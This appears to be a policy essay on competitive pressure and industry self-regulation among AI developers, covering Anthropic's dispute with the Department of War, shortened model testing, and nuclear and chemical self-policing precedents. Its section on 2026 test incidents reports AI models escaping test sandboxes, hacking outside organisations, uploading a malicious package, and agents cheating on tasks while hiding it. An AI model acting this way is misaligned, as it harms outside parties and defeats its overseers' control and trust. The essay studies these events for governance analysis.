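Google gives its reason in *Responsible AI*, and Meta explains why it included allies in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (2025). Meta also describes working with the weapons company Anduril on wearable equipment for soldiers, which goes well beyond letting agencies use a chatbot.

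### Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War

In autumn 2025 the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions before Claude could be added to a new military AI platform. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

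Anthropic had already loosened its rules considerably. By January 2026 its policy for the department allowed offensive cyber operations, which had not been among the exceptions it announced in 2024. The two remaining restrictions were only promises in a contract. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude, and could not alter or shut down a model once the department had it.

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February, called Anthropic's concerns understandable, and said the department had "many other vendors" that had never raised them. He said that if Anthropic did not agree by 27 February, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. He said he might instead use the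 Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, even work unrelated to defence. The formal designation, dated 3 March, was narrower and excluded Anthropic from supplying national security systems. A day later the department's chief negotiator, Emil Michael, told Amodei by email that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

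OpenAI had reached its own deal on the day of Trump's order. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. But the contract allows use for all lawful purposes, and it bars the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or department policy requires human control. The original text also left room for some monitoring of Americans' private information. Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called the claim that the deal prevented mass domestic surveillance "misleading at best".

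OpenAI replies that it can enforce its limits technically. Its models run only in the cloud, not on weapons, and the company operates its own classifiers and involves staff with security clearance. This is an advantage over Anthropic's arrangement, which had firmer wording but gave Anthropic no way to check compliance. OpenAI also says the contract holds the department to the relevant laws and policies as they stood when OpenAI signed, so the department can't widen its permissions by rewriting its own rules.

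A public backlash led to better terms in the deal. Altman told staff that OpenAI was working with the Pentagon on additions, according to Notebookcheck. On 2 March the company published new wording that prohibits deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial sellers. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement.

On 1 May the department cleared eight companies for its classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which by then owned xAI. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) quotes Michael as saying it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". The Miami Herald reports that the companies the department initially announced that day had accepted "any lawful use".

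Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, so the company challenged the government in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. She also noted that the department could choose any supplier it liked. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reports that Michael said afterwards that Anthropic was still a designated risk, because the second designation still stood.

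The appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the Department of War's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority thought the department reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it performing tasks the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the government since 2018.

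Anthropic's losses are hard to estimate. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports the company's claim that the designation had cost it billions of dollars in lost business. In the California case, "multiple billions" was a forecast of its 2026 losses if the measures took full effect, and the judge suspended most of the measures within a month. The losses she recorded as having already occurred were smaller. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a rival's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns.

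Even so, the forecast matters to any developer considering a similar stand. If "multiple billions" meant $3 billion, that would be 15 times the $200 million ceiling on Anthropic's contract with the department. Most of the expected cost came from the government's punishment rather than from losing the contract to a rival.

### Did one company's change cause the next?

Four developers loosened their rules within 13 months in 2024 and 2025, and the order and timing are consistent with each company following another. Their stated reasons don't support that explanation. None of them said it had to change because an American competitor had, and when Google cited global competition, it meant competition between countries. Companies may not admit to following a rival. But Amazon and Microsoft worked for the military throughout the nearly seven years in which Google kept its pledge, so having rivals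 without the restriction was not enough to make Google drop it.

A change of government can't explain the early changes either. OpenAI and Anthropic changed their rules under President Biden, and Meta made its announcement the day before the 2024 election. The new administration could help explain Google's timing.

Meta may have loosened its ban because it learned that the ban was unnecessary. The ban deterred American agencies that obeyed the licence, but it could not stop the Chinese military from using downloaded weights. This is a poor explanation for why companies loosened their rules on weapons in general, because no developer published tests showing that its models had become reliable enough.

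The best explanation for most of the changes is that the companies share a customer, the Pentagon. It was already interested in language models in 2023, and by January 2026 it required the same clause in every AI contract. The companies could have made similar changes by accepting its standard terms, without copying each other.

Rivals still mattered in 2026 because the department could turn to them instead. Claude was at first the only AI model available on classified networks, and Hegseth's threat to compel its supply suggests he did not consider the "many other vendors" good substitutes. Nine weeks after the deadline, the department had eight suppliers. Each company that signed weakened Anthropic's bargaining position, whatever its own reasons for signing. This supports the first part of the mechanism, in which each change puts companies that keep the restriction at a greater disadvantage.

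Anthropic could keep some government business because it had a clear technical lead over the others. Breaking Defense reported in May that the NSA was using Mythos Preview despite the ban. A developer with such a lead can evidently maintain restrictions that would make an ordinary supplier lose the whole account.

The evidence is weaker for the idea that criticism fades with each change. Thousands of Google employees protested against military work in 2018, and Google's reversal in 2025 drew much less opposition. But OpenAI's 2026 deal came after all of those changes, and the backlash still led to a contract change within three days. Claude reached the top of Apple's American app chart that weekend, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic. People could compare OpenAI with Anthropic, which had just refused, and that contrast probably mattered more than how many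 companies had already loosened their rules.

Competitive pressure doesn't affect every restriction equally, as Anthropic's own behaviour illustrates. On the day Amodei met Hegseth, the company withdrew its commitment to pause, citing competitors, but refused to give up two limits on military use. A pause would have slowed the whole company indefinitely, while the two limits affected a small part of its sales until the government made the consequences of keeping them more serious. Anthropic also told the department that abandoning the limits would contradict its deeply held values, but for many of its supporters, abandoning the pause commitment contradicted those values just as much.

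Under an "any lawful use" clause, the law is the main limit on how the military uses a model. If Congress prohibited the two uses Anthropic objected to, every supplier would have the same restriction and none would lose business by keeping it.

### Dropped risks, shorter tests and late reports

Outside military use, no single customer was asking for looser rules, so it should be easier to see when one company copied another. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its safety framework tracks, in the same revision that added its competitor clause. The earlier version would have barred the release of a model rated "High" for persuasion, and OpenAI had rated several models one step below that. OpenAI said the framework was for severe harms that are sudden or irreversible, so it would instead deal with persuasion through its rules against political campaigning and its investigations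 of misuse.

OpenAI's decision to remove its persuasion threshold didn't set off a chain of similar decisions. Anthropic and Meta had no such threshold to remove, and five months later Google DeepMind added one for harmful manipulation. OpenAI's decision may have been a mistake, but it didn't make the precaution noticeably harder for other companies to keep, since few customers choose a model for its ability to manipulate people.

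Testing periods show more competitive pressure. Outside testers had about six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023. The *Financial Times* reported that some had less than a week with OpenAI's o3 before its release in April 2025. OpenAI replied that it had automated many tests and struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation justifies some of the reduction, but it helps less with human uplift trials or when an expert needs time to find an unexpected fault.

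A long test sets a developer back further when models improve faster, so rivals can increase that disadvantage just by speeding up, without dropping any of their own rules. By 2026, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were both giving testers two to three weeks, which may reflect this shared pace more than one company copying the other.

Late model reports look the most like a case of one company following another. OpenAI launched its deep research agent in February 2025 and published the safety report about three weeks later. Google took about as long with Gemini 2.5 Pro in March. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a report, and xAI released Grok 4 in July and took six weeks to publish its report. No customer had demanded late or missing reports, and no research had shown that prompt ones were useless.

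Each company could also find a reason why its promise didn't apply. Google called its first release experimental, and OpenAI said GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model. If the earlier delays made the later ones easier, they probably did so by showing that a company could miss a report with little consequence. But all the companies were also rushing to release models, which could have caused the same delays on its own. California's law now requires such reports.

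Looser rules on sexual content began to spread between companies, then stopped. xAI introduced a flirtatious animated companion in July 2025 and a "spicy" setting for generated video soon afterwards. In August, OpenAI's Sam Altman gave the decision not to put a "sexbot avatar" in ChatGPT as an example of putting users ahead of growth. In October he announced that ChatGPT would allow erotic conversations with verified adults, arguing that OpenAI should treat adults as adults and now had better tools for spotting users in distress. Microsoft's AI chief said his company would not offer such a service. OpenAI postponed the launch, and the *Financial Times* reported in March 2026 that the company had shelved the plan indefinitely.

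### Where restrictions tightened instead

In contrast, several companies tightened protections for minors within a few months. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, and leaked rules showed that Meta had allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. OpenAI launched parental controls in September, and Meta announced its own in October. Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots and also faced lawsuits from bereaved families, barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November. By the end of the year OpenAI and Anthropic had described systems for detecting users who were probably under 18.

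These changes need the same scrutiny as the loosening, and competition doesn't explain them well either. In September the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they protected children from harm by companion chatbots, and California passed a law on such chatbots the following month. The companies faced the same regulator and the same legal threat, just as the military suppliers had the same customer.

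The costs were very different, though. Character.AI said that under-18s made up less than a tenth of its users, so it could exclude them from its main product and survive. A lawsuit over a child's death could bring large damages and badly harm a company's reputation. In the formula, a and r were large and k was small. No major customer wanted the protections removed, and a company that kept weaker ones could expect trouble from regulators rather than new business. This happened to xAI in January 2026, when users made Grok produce sexualised images of real women and children. Regulators in several countries intervened, and xAI restricted the feature within weeks.

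Developers tightened safeguards against biological weapons in much the same way in 2025. Anthropic activated stronger protections in May, OpenAI did so in July, and xAI described filters for dangerous biological and chemical requests in August. Their models were reaching similar levels of skill at about the same time, which may be enough to explain the timing. Hardly any paying customers wanted the blocked answers, so no developer could win much business by leaving the filters off. A developer could win business by shortening its testing, however, because almost every customer would like the new model sooner.

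## When one company's accident harms all of them

A developer that shortens its testing may win customers from its rivals, but it may also cause an accident that costs those rivals money. If the public can't tell careful AI companies from careless ones, an accident at one company can lead to lost sales, lawsuits and new laws for all of them. This shared reputational fate gives each developer a selfish reason to care how safe its competitors are.

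*Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, by Barnett and King, explains that the harm spreads because people who can't judge companies individually judge the whole industry. Governments and insurers also often apply one rule to every company because that is easier than telling them apart. For example, when the US government couldn't work out which companies had filled toxic waste dumps, it charged all chemical producers for the clean-up.

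One company's accident can harm its competitors even where customers can easily switch to them. Barnett and King cite a 1985 study by Jarrell and Peltzman, which found that a drug recall by one company lowered the share prices of 50 rivals by 1%. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company that made them.

Even when an accident at one developer would harm all of them, developers may not take a precaution that would benefit them all. Suppose there are five developers, and an accident at any of them would cost each of the five 100. A precaution costs a developer 6 and makes an accident there 2 percentage points less likely, which is worth 2 to each developer. No developer will pay 6 on its own for a benefit of 2. If all five take the precaution, each pays 6 and gains 10, so each comes out 4 ahead. But this is a prisoner's dilemma, because a developer that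 quietly skips the precaution while the other four take it comes out 8 ahead.

A developer may also be willing to pay for a rival's safety, because the rival's accident would harm it too. Suppose one of the five is a small company with little to lose, and it could cut its risk by 8 points at a cost of 6. It won't do so on its own, but each of the other four would gain 8, so any of them would profit even if it paid the full cost. Lending staff to a careless rival, or giving it a good misuse filter for free, can therefore make commercial sense, though each of the four would prefer that one of the others paid.

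The formula for a developer's decision leaves out the losses from rivals' accidents, because a developer suffers them whether or not it adopts the practice. It can reduce those losses only by influencing what its rivals do.

A company also has to expect a net loss from its competitors' accidents. If an accident sent the failing company's customers to its competitors, and each competitor gained more from them than the 100 it lost from the accident, the competitors would profit. AI customers sometimes distinguish between companies, as when Claude rose to the top of Apple's American app chart after OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon.

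### How nuclear utilities police each other

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania. The plant contained the damage, but the public reaction kept the American nuclear industry from expanding for more than three decades. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* describes how the industry transformed its safety standards afterwards. In December 1979 the utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect their own plants. Its founding chairman explained that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee".

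The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling considered whether oil companies should copy the institute, and described how it worked in about 2010. A team of about 20 people inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. They spent two weeks at the site and several more analysing data and writing their report. They watched operators respond to simulated emergencies and studied training, maintenance and safety culture, but avoided checklists, which encourage people to tick boxes.

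The institute then graded each site from 1 (best) to 5, but never published the grades. Once a year its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain it immediately. At most 15% of sites received a 3 or 4. A 5 meant a shutdown, and the institute had not given one since the late 1980s. At dinner it congratulated the plants with a 1 in front of the whole conference.

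Adoption of a practice may therefore depend more on who sees the results than on how much the public sees. The people with the most to lose from a bad plant saw the results of these inspections for every plant, while the public saw almost nothing. Secrecy probably also made the utilities more candid, since an honest report could not end up in a newspaper.

The utilities also had financial reasons to act on the grades. Their mutual insurer could see the grades and charged less to insure the best sites. A utility that left the institute would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight, and would have risked losing its cover, and none ever did leave. The institute also told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, about serious problems at particular plants.

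The institute showed its influence at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant. From December 1984 its inspectors reported widespread safety problems, including employees asleep on the job. The company's response did not satisfy them, and the regulator eventually ordered the plant to shut down. An industry panel convened by the institute condemned the company's plan to restart it, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. Even with a regulator's help, it took the institute at least three years to get the people in charge replaced.

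Nuclear plants became considerably safer. The commission reports far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns and a sixfold fall in the rate of radiation accidents since the 1980s. The institute doesn't deserve all the credit, because the regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. The Union of Concerned Scientists has criticised the institute for not inspecting some plants rigorously enough, and has asked whether its dependence on the industry's money compromises it. POGO's *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?* quotes a senior official at the regulator who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself".

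### Why chemical companies achieved less

In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. According to the industry's own polls, people who lived more than a few miles from a plant did not distinguish one chemical company from another.

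In 1989 the industry's main American trade association launched Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme, and required all its members to join. The programme contained more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress. During the period King and Lenox studied, no outsider had to check these assessments, and the association never expelled anyone for falling short.

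King and Lenox tested whether members cleaned up faster than other companies. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions that plants had to report to the government. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size and line of business. In the basic comparison, members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant after King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies. They found no sign that the programme helped, but they are cautious about saying that it did harm.

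Chemical companies as a whole cut their toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half in this period, with both members and non-members improving. Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were also more likely to join, perhaps because they had the most to gain from the programme's reputation. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) attributes such problems to the fact that, when self-regulation fails, much of the harm falls on the whole industry rather than on the company responsible.

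The programme may have done more to prevent accidents than to cut emissions. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, studied accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. Their estimates suggest that members had 0.66 to 5.75 fewer of these per 100 plants each year, depending on the method and the type of accident. This is compatible with the result on emissions, because an explosion makes the news and damages every chemical company's reputation, so members had more reason to press each other about explosions than about routine pollution.

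Barnett and King measured how much accidents at chemical plants and refineries damaged other companies' share prices. They studied 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000, and 735 companies with chemical operations. For each accident, they compared the other companies' share prices over the next five days with the prices expected from the wider market's movements. Before Bhopal, an average accident, which injured three or four employees, lowered the share prices of companies in the same line of business by about 0.3%. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, the loss was about 1.1%. After that, it was negligible.

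The figure for the years before Bhopal is uncertain because only about 4% of the observations, probably about four accidents, come from that period. The later fall is based on much more data. Barnett and King tested whether it reflected fading memories of Bhopal and found no significant effect of the passage of time.

The programme reduced the harm that members' accidents did to others, but members were no better protected than non-members from accidents at other companies. Barnett and King therefore consider it a public good, and say they can't fully explain why companies paid for it. Nash, who studied similar codes in other industries, also notes that companies can get many of a trade association's benefits without joining.

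Responsible Care seems to have repaired the industry's reputation without making its members cut pollution any faster than other companies. Barnett and King think it worked because members were open with the public, giving thousands of plant tours and responding quickly with information after an accident. This is a serious problem for the hope that a shared reputation will make AI safer. Companies that fear for their shared reputation can spend money on reassuring the public instead of on precautions, and if the public is reassured, the companies lose the fear that might have led them to take precautions later.

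### When self-policing works

The nuclear institute had only 26 utilities, so any that shirked was sure to be noticed. King and Lenox add that government regulation limited economic competition between utilities. A utility that spent more on safety was unlikely to lose customers to a cheaper one, and it could let a rival's engineers into its control room without giving away valuable secrets. The business at stake, k in the formula, was therefore close to zero.

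Accidents also have to be visible. An airline can't hide a crash, and every airline loses passengers when people are afraid to fly. In the 1950s there were 14 or 15 major airline accidents a year, and only a fifth of Americans were willing to fly. By 1991 there were four or five accidents a year despite at least ten times as many flights, so the accident rate per flight had fallen at least 28-fold.

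Inspection and penalties matter because members can otherwise sign up and do nothing. Andrew King, who worked on both chemical industry papers, concludes in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and usually on outside checks. Responsible Care later moved towards outside checks, partly in response to his research with Lenox.

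Self-policing can fail badly when the government relies on it. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The commission's chairman ended the programme in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed", after banks such as Bear Stearns misjudged the risk of a fall in house prices. Also in 2008, a dam failure in Tennessee released more than a billion gallons of coal ash, a waste that power companies managed under a voluntary plan instead of federal rules.

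### The test incidents of 2026

Frontier AI has even fewer leading companies than nuclear power has utilities, and in 2026 several of them had similar accidents. Mascellino reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. According to Anthropic's assessment in September, testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the real internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Meta disclosed a similar incident in August, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

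The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was more alarming. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin writes that the agents organised themselves to break out of a contained environment and cheat on their tasks, and hid what they were doing. Martin thinks the attack and an Anthropic report on attempts to use Claude for bioweapons research were among the main reasons public opinion shifted.

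Four leading developers had made similar mistakes, so outsiders had reason to worry about the whole industry. The developers train their models in similar ways and test them in similar environments, so a failure at one is evidence that the others could fail in the same way. A careful company can suffer unfairly when another's accident damages the industry's reputation, but here no leading developer could easily claim that the problem was someone else's.

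But these accidents are less visible than a plane crash, and outsiders learned of many of them from the company responsible. A developer that reports an intrusion embarrasses its competitors as well as itself, so shared fate can also give the whole industry a reason to stay silent. The utilities avoided this problem by sharing the lessons from each inspection on a private website, with the plant's name removed.

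### Who has paid for the incidents

Evidence that investors punished any developer is hard to find. Martin notes that AI stocks fell in the week of September's calls to slow development, but investors may have cared more about the threat those calls posed to the companies' growth than about the accidents. Two weeks later, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. The same day, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's executives had brushed aside safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI evidently didn't think its accidents had frightened investors away, though seeking that valuation doesn't show that investors would accept it.

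OpenAI delayed its share offering, possibly because of the accident. Altman said the company would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions". Anthropic, which had disclosed four intrusions of its own, went ahead with its offering in November, and its shares rose strongly on their first day.

Customers don't seem to have left in large numbers either. Anthropic's revenue kept growing quickly in the quarter when it disclosed most of its intrusions, although it might have grown faster without them. There is also no good evidence that customers moved from the developers with the worst incidents to those with the best records.

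Barnett and King's method could properly test whether one AI company's accident harms the others, but there isn't enough data yet. Eight incidents and five listed companies would provide 40 observations, compared with more than 30,000 in the chemical study. If share prices varied as much as they did in that study, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points. The largest average loss in the chemical study was just over a third of that, so a real effect of the same size could easily go undetected.

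So far, governments have done more than the market to make developers bear the consequences of each other's accidents. CBS News reported in October that the Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. Later that month, according to Axios, the agency said that people at other AI companies had also received demands for testimony. The White House asked xAI and Nvidia for commitments too, although neither had disclosed any of these intrusions.

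### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Its main text fits on one page. Mascellino describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including the risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons.
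2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

Companies should also make sure their models don't hack or access systems in unintended ways. This recommendation is clearly a response to the summer's incidents. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards.

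Executives were explicit about their concern for the industry's reputation. Open Magazine reports that Mark Zuckerberg stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. According to Basu, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that "safety is how trust is earned".

The accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026), although President Trump called it "morally binding". It creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump said AI companies should police themselves. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord lets the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start".

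The accord improves on the original Responsible Care by calling for outside auditors from the start, and the White House's 31 December deadline for hiring them adds some pressure. But each company's audit goes to its own board, so Amodei, unlike the utility executives, won't learn how Google's controls compare with Anthropic's. The accord also doesn't require an auditor who finds a serious fault to tell a regulator.

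### The proposed standards body

The idea for a stronger institution came from a July 2026 essay by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, which proposed an American-led standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the body that oversees stockbrokers. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, relays a CNN report that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release. The talks began before the alarm of September.

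FINRA would be hard to copy. It is a private organisation, but the law generally requires brokers who deal with the public to belong to it. It inspects them and can fine them or expel them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves its rules and hears appeals against its decisions. An AI body could copy the inspections without new legislation, but would probably need a law to make membership compulsory.

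| | Nuclear institute | Responsible Care in the 1990s | White House Accord | AI body with FINRA's powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | All 26 nuclear utilities | 130 to 160 of about 1,500 companies | 6 companies | Every frontier developer |
| Competition between members | Limited | Strong | Very strong | Very strong |
| Who inspects | The institute and other utilities' staff | The company itself | Its own staff and an outside auditor | The body's staff |
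| Who sees the results | All the chief executives and the insurer, with serious problems reported to the regulator | The trade association | The company's board | The body and a federal agency |
| Penalties | Higher premiums, loss of insurance, a shutdown by the regulator | Expulsion, never used | None stated | Fines and expulsion |

The last column describes what a body with FINRA's powers could do, and the companies may settle for a much weaker one. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers alone can't change companies' behaviour. She thinks testers also need measurement standards, ways to report failed safety checks to the right outsiders, and rules that force companies to fix the problems testers find.

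AI developers would find it harder to inspect each other than utilities do. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would see research worth billions of dollars. The oil spill commission heard the same worry about drilling technology. Elon Musk has proposed that American and leading Chinese companies test each other's models before release. This would reveal less of their research, because testers can examine a model's behaviour without seeing how its developer trained it. But such tests would miss failures in a company's internal monitoring, and catching those failures is one of the main reasons to embed evaluators.

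A permanent staff of independent inspectors would reduce the risk to trade secrets, and the industry can afford one. The nuclear institute's budget in 2010 was $99 million, and Anthropic alone expects to spend about twice that each year on its evaluation partnership with Accenture.

A substitute for the nuclear insurer may be harder to find. Anthropic has warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, and no mutual insurer is in a position to cancel a developer's policy. Suppliers might be able to play this role instead. Barnett and King note that large chemical companies reportedly used their buying power to make suppliers follow Responsible Care. Nvidia, which has signed the accord and sells chips to many developers, could in theory require its customers to accept inspections. But it would lose sales, and a joint refusal to supply a company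 could break antitrust law.

### An accident that leaves no second chance

Companies that share a reputation usually have a strong motive to protect it together only after an accident, and the worst AI accident might be too destructive for anyone to learn from. The nuclear industry was fortunate that its warning was an accident the plant could contain. The chemical industry's accident killed thousands of people, and the industry still took almost five years to start its American safety programme.

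Much depends on whether smaller accidents come first. If serious but survivable accidents were 20 times as likely as catastrophic ones, the first accident of either kind would have about a 5% chance of being catastrophic. If they were only twice as likely, the chance would be 33%. Nobody knows the real ratio for AI, and catastrophes could make up a larger share of these accidents as models become more capable.

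The intrusions of 2026 at least show that AI can produce warnings without a catastrophe, and the companies signed the accord about two months after Anthropic's first disclosures. An industry can respond quickly to such a warning and keep up the response for decades. After the American submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, the Navy created a new safety system within 54 days. When the oil spill commission reported in 2011, the Navy had not lost any submarine certified under that system. But the Navy could order its staff and contractors to comply, while AI developers have to agree among themselves or wait for a law.

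Companies also tend to prepare for the accident they have just had. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil in 1989, the oil industry and the government made tankers safer and improved their response to tanker spills. They did too little to apply those lessons to deepwater drilling, where the Deepwater Horizon disaster happened 21 years later. AI companies may likewise become good at keeping test environments off the internet but remain unprepared for a different failure.

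The size of a potential catastrophe increases a company's financial incentive to prevent it only up to a point, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. When one company's accident would harm the others too, more companies have a reason to prevent it, but none has a financial reason to treat the worst outcome as worse than bankruptcy.

Inspectors can partly solve the problem of timing by acting on small faults before they cause an accident. The regulator shut Peach Bottom after staff were found asleep, though they had not caused a meltdown. Embedded evaluators could do the same for AI if finding a gap in one company's monitoring led every company to check its own. This works only for dangers that show early signs. A thief may copy a model's weights without anyone noticing, and a model that is good enough at hiding its aims may behave perfectly until it does something irreversible.
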